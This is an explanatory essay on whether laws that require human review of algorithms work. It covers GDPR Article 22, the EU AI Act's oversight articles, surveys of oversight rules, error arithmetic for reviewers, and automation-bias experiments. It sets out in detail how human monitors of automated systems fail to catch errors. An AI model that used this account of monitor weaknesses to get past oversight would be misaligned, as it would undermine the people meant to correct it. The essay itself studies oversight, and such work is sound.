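# Does mandated human oversight of algorithms work? The evidence, and what it implies for correcting far more capable AI

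## What human-oversight rules require

A human-oversight mandate is a rule that lets an organisation use an algorithm only if a person reviews its outputs, approves them or can override them. Data-protection laws, AI laws and rules on police technology contain such mandates, as do the manuals for risk-scoring tools. Armed forces attach similar conditions to weapons that select targets. The hope is to combine the consistency of an algorithm with a person who notices when it has made an error or missed something about the case.

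New Jersey's courts adopted a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in 2017. It gives judges a score that estimates the risk of releasing an arrested person, and the judge decides whether that person goes home or stays in jail until trial. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that developed the tool, stresses that judges need not follow the score, and the state's courts write that it does not replace judicial discretion. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes both statements in a survey of human-oversight rules. When the score is wrong about a defendant, the rule protects that person only if the judge notices and departs from the score. The rule does harm if the judge departs just as readily from scores that are right. Whether the required human check works as the rule assumes depends on how people behave, so a legislature cannot settle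 the question by writing the rule.

### Data protection and the word "solely"

The best-known civilian rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, but people affected by an excepted decision can generally still ask for a human to review it afterwards.

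Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software refuses a loan and nobody reviews the refusal, the article applies. If a clerk presses a key to confirm each refusal, then read literally, it does not, however little thought the clerk gives to it. This is nominal review, which satisfies the rule on paper but has almost no chance of changing a wrong output. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data-protection authorities, wrote in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner added in 2020 that a rubber stamp does not take a decision outside the article. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

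The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists several common but flawed assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One is that a decision is not automated so long as a human supervises it. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and they frequently followed the tool. That alone does not show that they deferred uncritically, since they would also follow a tool that was usually right. The EDPS's advice does not depend on this example. It says that where operators rely heavily on a recommendation, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding by itself and organise the oversight accordingly.

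Canada's federal government instead framed its rule as a duty to include a person. Under the 2021 wording of its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, agencies may not take decisions with a likely "high" or "very high" impact without "specific human intervention points", and "the final decision must be made by a human". This rules out a loan refusal that no person sees. It arguably still allows someone to approve the algorithm's output with a keystroke, because the quoted words require human involvement without specifying what the person must do.

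### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes into far more detail about the person overseeing the system. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for recruitment, credit, policing and the courts. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseer's main job is to catch dangers that remain despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

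The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 4 obliges the provider to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without adequate independent checking;
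- interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The power to override is part of case-by-case review, in which a person judges a single output when it appears. The stop button acts on the whole system, so whoever can press it holds part of system-level authority, which is the power to refuse, halt, withdraw or retrain the algorithm as a whole.

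The AI Act asks providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but a person can know about the bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also argue, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer with four hundred files to check in one afternoon, for instance, is under time pressure that the software company did not create and cannot fix by putting a warning in the manual.

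For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if the legislator considers it disproportionate.

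Article 26 sets out deployers' duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which gives the text from before the summer's amendments, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also inform people when a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. They may otherwise organise their staff as they choose. Neither article specifies what share of the system's errors an overseer should catch, how long a case should take, or what rate of mistaken overrides is too high.

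Neither article binds anyone yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were late. The EU postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), in force since 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, credit, policing and the courts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. All the main milestones are expected to apply by that date, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

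Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a practitioners' note, reported the dates unchanged as of 20 November 2026. It advises companies not to count on a further delay, because the legislator fixed the dates and did not tie them to the publication of standards. Older systems stay outside the Act unless someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare agency with an ageing scoring tool may therefore have almost four more years. Because Article 14 is not yet in operation, the existing research on reviewers comes from studies of other rules and from laboratory experiments.

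The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, not yet final in November, say that putting a person into the decision process does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. An organisation may be able to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a human, but under the AI Act the system stays high-risk and the human has to meet the conditions above.

### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases recur in all these debates and have long been used in the one about autonomous weapons. A person is "in the loop" when no decision takes effect unless they act, and "on the loop" when the system runs by itself but they can intervene. Writers use both terms loosely, and Baum and Laux try to define them more precisely in terms of cause and effect.

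On their definition, someone is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot generate an effective output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare the person to a gate. Someone is on the loop if the process generates its output when nobody outside it intervenes, but that person's intervention could prevent, modify or override the output. They call this role corrective and compare the person to a switch.

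The difference is clearest when the person does nothing. On a standard scale of automation, a level-five computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, while a level-six computer acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. A distracted human therefore blocks the action at level five but allows it at level six. One person can also hold several roles at once. A driver may have to confirm each lane change, may override the car's choice of route, and has no chance to step in during emergency braking, though the driver might have set its sensitivity beforehand.

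The New Jersey judge is in the loop, since no defendant is released or jailed on the basis of the score until the judge rules. According to Baum and Laux, that alone does not make the judge an overseer of the algorithm. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the process and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. Someone who must click "approve" before anything happens is in the loop, but if they approve everything without judgment, they are not monitoring the process or reducing any risk. Baum and Laux therefore think a well-run on-the-loop arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the in-the-loop arrangement that the wording of Article 22 seems to call for.

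*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Baum and Laux are among the co-authors, so this is not independent support, but Article 26 already requires something similar of deployers.

Baum and Laux go further and claim that an overseer, as such, is never a necessary link in the decision chain. That is harder to reconcile with the Act, because its rule on biometric matches forbids action until two people have confirmed the match. This requirement is a gate by their own definition, and it appears in an article headed "Human oversight". They do say that they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. They also accept that one person may hold both roles, but warn that someone whose action keeps the process moving may lose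 the distance needed to criticise it. Where no second person is available, they suggest an independent overseer higher up who looks at patterns across many cases, or a design that shows reviewers where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark. The objection does not undermine the narrower claim that a law can ensure that someone signs off on every decision without ensuring that anyone is able to correct one.

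### Green's survey of 41 documents

To see how widely governments rely on such rules and how they word them, Green collected laws and bills, guidance from governments or bodies they had appointed, and manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. These were the scores used in criminal justice and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. He searched for recent laws on AI and privacy, followed up academic writing and news stories, looked for documents from the tools' vendors and managers, and kept whatever discussed human use or oversight of algorithms.

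That left 41 documents. Green looked in each for the central principle of human oversight and coded them inductively, drawing his categories from the texts. The sorting was fairly simple because the documents share many words and phrases.

| Approach | Documents | Laws and bills | Guidance | Papers on the US tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | GDPR, Article 22 |
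| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 | Canada's Directive |
| Demand "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Washington State's facial-recognition law |

Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit "solely" automated decisions by default, while Brazil, Bahrain, Québec and Uganda permit them but require protections for the people affected. Twelve of the laws on solely automated decisions expressly include a right to human intervention after a decision is made, which helps only people who know about the right and have the means to use it.

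The documents about discretion mostly offer reassurance. The COMPAS score predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, and its developer, Northpointe, encourages staff to override it as appropriate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing if they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, and the criticism seems right. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so one that is never allowed to change a sentence is useless.

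Calls for "meaningful" input are the most demanding. Green finds that they require reviewers to have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's advice. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely. The EDPS has since defined it as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, though it says it is not offering a legal interpretation. Under that definition, one can tell whether oversight is meaningful only by looking at its results.

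Green's counts cover only the documents he collected, not all the world's law. One person did the coding, and ten of the fourteen documents on discretion are included because he searched specifically for papers on two disputed kinds of tool. For the AI Act, he had only the Commission's 2021 proposal, which he placed in the "meaningful" group. The wording he quotes is a better guide to what the rules require than the proportions are.

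Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms and shift the blame for harm onto front-line staff. An agency could test whether a given group of reviewers can oversee a given tool before putting it to use, but Green found no policy that required such a test.

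## When a human check reduces errors: the arithmetic

A test of whether reviewers can oversee an algorithm would have to measure two rates. The detection rate, h, is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that reviewers overrule. The false-override rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that reviewers overrule. Whether review lowers or raises the number of errors also depends on the algorithm's error rate, p.

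Suppose an algorithm handles 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, correcting 30% of the wrong outputs (h = 30%) and overturning 10% of the correct ones (f = 10%). The reviewer fixes 30 of the 100 wrong outputs and leaves 70, but also introduces 90 new errors by overturning 90 of the 900 correct outputs. The process makes 160 errors, compared with 100 for the algorithm alone.

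This reviewer has some ability to spot bad outputs, since they are three times as likely to overrule a wrong one as a correct one. But there are nine correct outputs for every wrong one, so the reviewer adds three errors for every one they catch.

### The break-even condition

Errors differ in what they cost. Let L be the cost of letting a wrong output through and G the cost of overruling a correct one. Per case, review saves h × p × L on average and loses f × (1 − p) × G. It therefore helps only if

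h × p × L > f × (1 − p) × G

or, rearranged,

h / f > ((1 − p) / p) × (G / L).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, h/f must exceed 9 when the algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, and 99 when it is wrong in 1%. The reviewer above has a ratio of 3, which is too low in both cases. At p = 1%, even a reviewer who caught every error would do more harm than good by overruling more than about one in a hundred correct outputs.

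A reviewer who increases the number of errors can still be worth having if some errors cost much more than others. If an algorithm proposes which benefit claims to stop, a wrong stop that goes through may leave a family without rent money, while overruling a correct stop means the agency overpays for a few more weeks. If the first error costs 100 (L) and the second costs 10 (G), the algorithm's 100 errors cost 10,000 without review. With the same poor reviewer, 70 wrong stops cost 7,000 and 90 mistaken overrides cost 900, for a total of 7,900. Errors rise from 100 to 160, but the review is worthwhile as long as checking the 1,000 files costs less than 2,100. Excluding the cost of checking, this reviewer breaks even at this error rate when L is three times G.

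Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and the condition captures both. Under this condition, a check can stop being useful when the algorithm improves. If the vendor cuts the error rate p to 1% and the reviewer carries on as before, the reviewer corrects 3 of the 10 remaining errors and overturns 99 of the 990 correct outputs. At the same costs as before, the total cost of errors is 1,000 without review and 1,690 with it. For review to help again, the reviewer would have to become much less ready to overrule the algorithm, but they may not know that the software has changed.

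The condition assumes that overruling a wrong output corrects it, which is true of yes-or-no decisions. But a doctor who rejects a bad treatment plan can replace it with another bad one. When there are more than two options, h should include only the errors that the reviewer corrects.

### Which outputs reach the reviewer

The relevant p is the error rate among the outputs that people check, which can be very different from the algorithm's overall error rate. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric identification, for example, applies only to matches. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted. The system recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly matches one in a thousand of the others, so it produces about 109 matches, of which 100 are wrong. It errs on roughly 0.1% of faces, but p among the matches is above 90%. If wrongly accepting a match is as bad as wrongly rejecting one,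 h/f now only has to exceed 0.09 for the check to help. The reviewer who made things worse in the first example would clear 30 innocent people here and let about one wanted person go.

Checking only the matches also lets L and G differ, because L becomes the harm from stopping an innocent person and G the harm from missing a wanted one. By contrast, when a judge sees every risk score, jailing someone needlessly does the same harm whether the judge followed a wrong score or departed from a correct one. There is therefore less reason to treat the judge's mistaken overrides as less harmful than mistakes made by following the score.

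An organisation can use this arithmetic to decide which cases its reviewers should check. Suppose the algorithm reports its confidence, and the 100 least confident outputs in the original 1,000 cases contain 50 of the 100 errors. If the reviewer checks only those 100 outputs, with the same h and f, they correct 15 errors and introduce 5, so the total number of errors falls from 100 to 90. Checking the other 900 would correct 15 more errors but introduce 85. The example assumes that the confidence scores are informative and that the reviewer performs equally well on both groups, and an organisation cannot take either assumption for granted.

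UK data-protection rules discourage this kind of targeting. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises more human input when a confidence score is low. But its *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* states that a system escapes the rules on solely automated decisions only if every decision involves meaningful human intervention. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *New ICO guidance on ADM*, reports that the ICO's 2026 draft guidance does not accept ad hoc spot checks either. An organisation may still send only the doubtful cases to a person, but it must then treat the rest as automated decisions and provide the required safeguards, such as a right to contest the outcome. An organisation that wants to avoid those duties has a reason to have a person check all 1,000 files, including the 900 where that person does more harm than good.

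### Telling errors apart and being ready to overrule

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, imagines a hospital tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and asks how often the doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose that each doctor makes a fresh yes-or-no diagnosis and overrules the tool whenever the two disagree. The final answer is then always the doctor's, so 1,000 patients get 200 wrong diagnoses, compared with 100 from the tool alone. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, they correct 80 of its 100 errors (h = 80%) but also overrule 180 of its 900 correct diagnoses (f = 20%).

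A reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm can therefore help only by overruling selectively, where there is some particular sign that the output is wrong. How well a person does this depends on two things that are easy to confuse: how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and how much evidence they want before they overrule.

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from response bias in any judgment made on noisy evidence, such as whether a witness has seen a face before. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to oversight, which they argue is effective only if people reliably detect errors. Here, sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one on a given amount of evidence. The paper lists features of the task,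 the system and the person that can affect either one.

The theory provides a formula for each. With h as the rate of hits and f as the rate of false alarms, sensitivity is

d′ = Z(h) − Z(f)

and the threshold, or criterion, is

c = −½ × [Z(h) + Z(f)].

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the person overrules on weaker evidence.

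The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly claims to know 16% of new ones. The other recognises 98% but also claims to know half of the new faces. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are about equally good, but the first gets 84% of answers right and the second 74% because the second says yes more readily.

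The reviewer in the opening example has a d′ of about 0.76. The table compares that reviewer with a stronger one, whose d′ is 2, as each becomes more willing to overrule the algorithm. It uses the simplest form of the theory, in which the evidence for correct and for wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. As before, there are 1,000 cases, and the algorithm alone makes 100 errors.

| False-override rate f | Weaker reviewer: h | Weaker reviewer: errors left | Stronger reviewer: h | Stronger reviewer: errors left |
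|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 11% | 110 | 50% | 70 |
| 10% | 30% | 160 | 76% | 114 |
| 16% | 40% | 202 | 84% | 159 |
| 50% | 78% | 472 | 98% | 452 |

Further down the table, both reviewers catch more of the algorithm's errors, but more errors remain in total. The stronger reviewer improves on the algorithm only by letting half of its mistakes pass in order to overrule very few correct outputs. No threshold helps the weaker reviewer much. If both kinds of error count equally, that reviewer does best by overruling almost nothing, which would prevent about one error in 9,000 cases.

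The ICO asks organisations to train reviewers to have "a healthy level of scepticism". If that only lowers their threshold for overriding the system, they miss fewer errors but make more false overrides, and at p = 10%, with both mistakes equally bad, the extra false overrides outweigh the errors caught. Where missed errors are much worse, the same advice can be right. With L = 100 and G = 10, moving the weaker reviewer from f = 10% to f = 50% cuts the total cost from 7,900 to about 6,700, even though the number of errors nearly triples. Telling reviewers to be sceptical is therefore sensible only if they know roughly what p, L and G are. The ICO also recommends giving reviewers a sense of how often the system could be wrong, which may well be the more useful half of its advice.

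*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that the threshold can move without any change in skill. The experiment gave 290 people in the UK word puzzles that asked them to judge whether 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help. Others saw recommendations that were prepared with GPT-4 and right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other readings. Another group had only the tools.

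Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold for accepting a theme did. All three groups that saw a recommendation required less evidence than the unaided group, with thresholds (c) lower by 0.19 to 0.34. The threshold of the group with tools but no recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group's, though its members took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation.

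The "signal" in this study was a theme in a puzzle, not an AI error, so the results do not measure h or f. They do show that two systems can lead to the same accuracy but different kinds of human mistake. Benk and Miller add that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of such puzzles predicted d′ but not the threshold. However, the participants were members of the public who did 20 puzzles each, which is limited evidence for that conclusion.

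The most obvious candidate for raising d′, the reviewer's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, is information that the algorithm lacks. The ICO suggests that reviewers might speak to the person concerned, and argues that a reviewer who sees only the algorithm's data may not be providing meaningful review. Asking people to think harder about the same data is less certain to work. In an experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, making participants form their own assessment did not improve their oversight. The paper suggests indicators of uncertainty, and monitoring by hospitals and developers, who can look for malfunctions across many patients at once.

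### What the override rate can show

Organisations rarely know h or f, but they can easily count how often reviewers overrule the algorithm. This override rate equals p × h + (1 − p) × f, so it counts correct and mistaken overrides together. In the opening example, the reviewer overruled 120 of 1,000 outputs, or 12%. A reviewer who caught all 100 errors and wrongly overturned 20 correct outputs would have the same rate and leave 20 errors. One who overruled 12% of outputs at random would leave 196 errors on average.

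A low override rate is just as ambiguous. When p is 1%, a perfect reviewer agrees with the algorithm 99% of the time and has more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing to overrule in a batch of 100 cases. A reviewer who approves everything leaves 10 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer who corrects 30% of the algorithm's errors (h) and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct decisions (f) leaves 106, yet their 102 overrides look like evidence of diligence.

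If an organisation has an independent estimate of p, the override rate can prove that review is failing, though not that it works. Each error caught requires an override, so h can be at most the override rate divided by p. If the algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers overrule 2%, they miss at least four in five errors. If they overrule 15%, some of those overrides must be mistakes.

Regulators treat constant agreement as a warning sign. The ICO considers analysing why, and how often, reviewers accept or reject outputs a key part of monitoring. It says that if reviewers routinely agree and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed the outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition leaves room for a careful reviewer who routinely agrees with a very accurate system. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test under Article 22A of the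 UK GDPR has been whether there was "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This is narrower than whether review reduces errors, because a person can be meaningfully involved and still be wrong. The danger is that a company reads the guidance as a demand for more disagreement and sets an informal quota of overrides. That would improve its paperwork but make its decisions worse, unless the reviewers could pick out the errors.

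How reviewers work is better evidence of rubber-stamping than how often they agree with the tool. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 report on automated recruitment, describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager reads the green candidates first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red rejections are automated decisions. In this example, h is close to zero for good candidates whom the tool wrongly scored red, and perhaps quite high for weak ones whom it wrongly scored green. A single average for h would hide how little the check protects the good candidates scored red.

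Override logs can also make an algorithm worse if developers use them as corrections when they retrain it. In the opening example, 90 of the 120 overrides were mistakes, so three-quarters of these corrections would be wrong. The ICO's audit toolkit *Human review* warns that reviewers can introduce new errors, and says organisations should test their review process on a sample of decisions.

### Measuring the two rates

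The same toolkit suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. These planted errors measure h. Measuring f also requires including outputs known to be correct and counting how many the reviewer overturns. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, calls for testing both in each high-risk use, by checking whether people can exploit good advice and ignore or correct bad advice.

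Such tests have to be large when the algorithm is accurate. At p = 1%, and if a missed error and a mistaken override do equal harm, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors must keep f below about 0.3%. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would need to see the reviewer handle around 1,000 correct outputs without one mistaken override. Planting errors makes h faster to measure, since 50 wrong outputs would otherwise take about 5,000 ordinary cases to appear. But reviewers who see many planted errors may overrule the algorithm more readily than they normally would.

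*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares this kind of empirical testing with checklists, which an auditor might use to confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one with any values of h and f. Empirical tests need people who can design and interpret them, and their results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update or a change of staff. The paper suggests combining the two, with testing where a checklist gives no clear answer.

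Some errors also lack an agreed definition. Langer and colleagues point out that applying signal detection to unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness first, and the available standards can conflict. Suppose a hiring tool ranks two candidates, and the reviewer reverses the order to even out the selection rates of two groups. The reversal may correct an error under a standard that requires equal selection rates, but it may be a false override under one that requires the tool to treat identical qualifications identically. h and f are undefined until the organisation decides which standard applies.

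## Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers who let many errors through may not have looked at the evidence, or may have looked and found the wrong answer convincing. Some lack the knowledge to judge the output. Others notice that something is wrong but let the output stand. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with another.

### A cockpit with an unreliable aid

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

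*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the plane and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the plane passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had the computer aid, which displayed a prompt and a recommended response for each event. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

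Over 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed when the aid gave no prompt (6 events) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompts followed (6 events) | 3.92 | none to follow |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

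Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They followed 65% of its wrong prompts, even though the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted those prompts. Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong prompts.

Skitka and her colleagues write in the abstract of their 1999 paper that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the six events the aid missed, but the aided group did better over all 100 events because the prompts helped with ordinary events more than the failures hurt.

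However, the students' checking contributed very little to that result. Someone who always obeyed the aid would have handled 88 events correctly, and the average aided student handled 88.67. In the terms of the previous section, these students caught about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures (h = 47%) and mishandled about 5 of the 88 events on which it was right (f = 6%), so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The 47% is, if anything, too high, because the experimenters counted any response to an event the aid missed, right or wrong, as noticing it.

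The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. These results rest on a questionnaire that 39 people filled in after the flights, so they are weak evidence about causes, but they suggest that people can doubt a machine and still stop checking it.

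Professional pilots made the same sort of mistake. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), pilots on simulated flights saw a false engine-fire warning after experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, and then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Instructions, training and a second person

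Skitka's second experiment tested obvious remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's prompts, and another learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every prompt.

None of these measures changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions and 3.31 for those ordered to verify. Neither the "Verify" label nor adding a second person significantly affected either kind of error.

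Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental research and concluded that training does not remove the bias. Skitka's figures are consistent with that, since the best-trained group still followed more than 40% of the wrong prompts. Awareness of the bias cut one kind of error by a third and did not change the other, which gives a rough idea of what the AI Act might gain by requiring providers to make overseers aware of automation bias.

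The result for pairs applies less directly to the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches. In the experiment, one student had the controls while the other watched the same screen and did multiplication problems. Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately, which should make it harder for them to rely on each other. But they may still make the same mistake if both see the software's answer first.

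### Attention when errors are rare

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. Participants in Skitka's simulator had to attend to the joystick constantly, while the gauges mostly stayed in their normal range. A reviewer with a long queue of files is in a similar position.

Monitoring can fail even when the person monitoring has no other task. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Plants therefore use alarms to detect rare faults, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a log so that they pay attention,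 but Bainbridge observes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

The vigilance experiments apply most directly to a person on the loop, who watches and only occasionally steps in. A person in the loop has to act on every case. But a caseworker who signs 300 approvals is in much the same position as the operator with the log, because a signature does not show that the caseworker read the file.

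Bainbridge also argues that operators will not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. If so, the calculation in the previous section overestimated how many errors reviewers catch, because it kept their detection rate constant when the vendor cut the algorithm's error rate from 10% to 1%. Suppose the detection rate also falls, from 30% to 10%, as the reviewer gets used to finding nothing. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer then catches one of the ten errors. The aid in Skitka's study failed in 12 of 100 events, so her students had far more reminders to check than users of a very accurate system would get.

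One response is to plant errors so that reviewers stay alert. Bainbridge considered the equivalent for control rooms and thought that artificially increasing the rate of computer failure would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system.

### Displayed answers and fading skills

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong recommendations from a decision-support system while they read mammograms, and their accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The radiologists were looking closely at the right evidence, but the displayed answer still affected their conclusions.

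Making reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's output did not improve oversight in the medical diagnosis experiment described in the previous section. It also takes up much of the time that organisations buy such tools to save.

Even a reviewer who works independently needs the skill to do so, and Bainbridge expected automation to erode that skill. She wrote about plant operators who must take over when the automatic controls fail. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. People also retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and develop it only by acting and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not acquire in the same way.

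Operators also keep a mental picture of the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who has only been monitoring doesn't have it when the alarm sounds, which is when they need it most.

The same could easily happen to loan officers or benefit caseworkers who stop assessing files from scratch, although Bainbridge was reasoning about control rooms and had no data on clerks. She recommended practice, either on a simulator or through a short period of hands-on control in each shift. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. A company that automates to save on skilled staff is unlikely to budget for that training.

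### Checking a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which applies her idea to the study of people and machines at work, defines an irony as a solution that expands a problem instead of solving it. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge considered this irony more serious than the limits of attention.

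Bainbridge gave two reasons why it is difficult for a person to monitor an automated system. The monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or displays. The computer may also decide faster than a person can, use more factors and apply its criteria more precisely, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can then judge only at a higher level whether its decisions seem "acceptable". If the organisation bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

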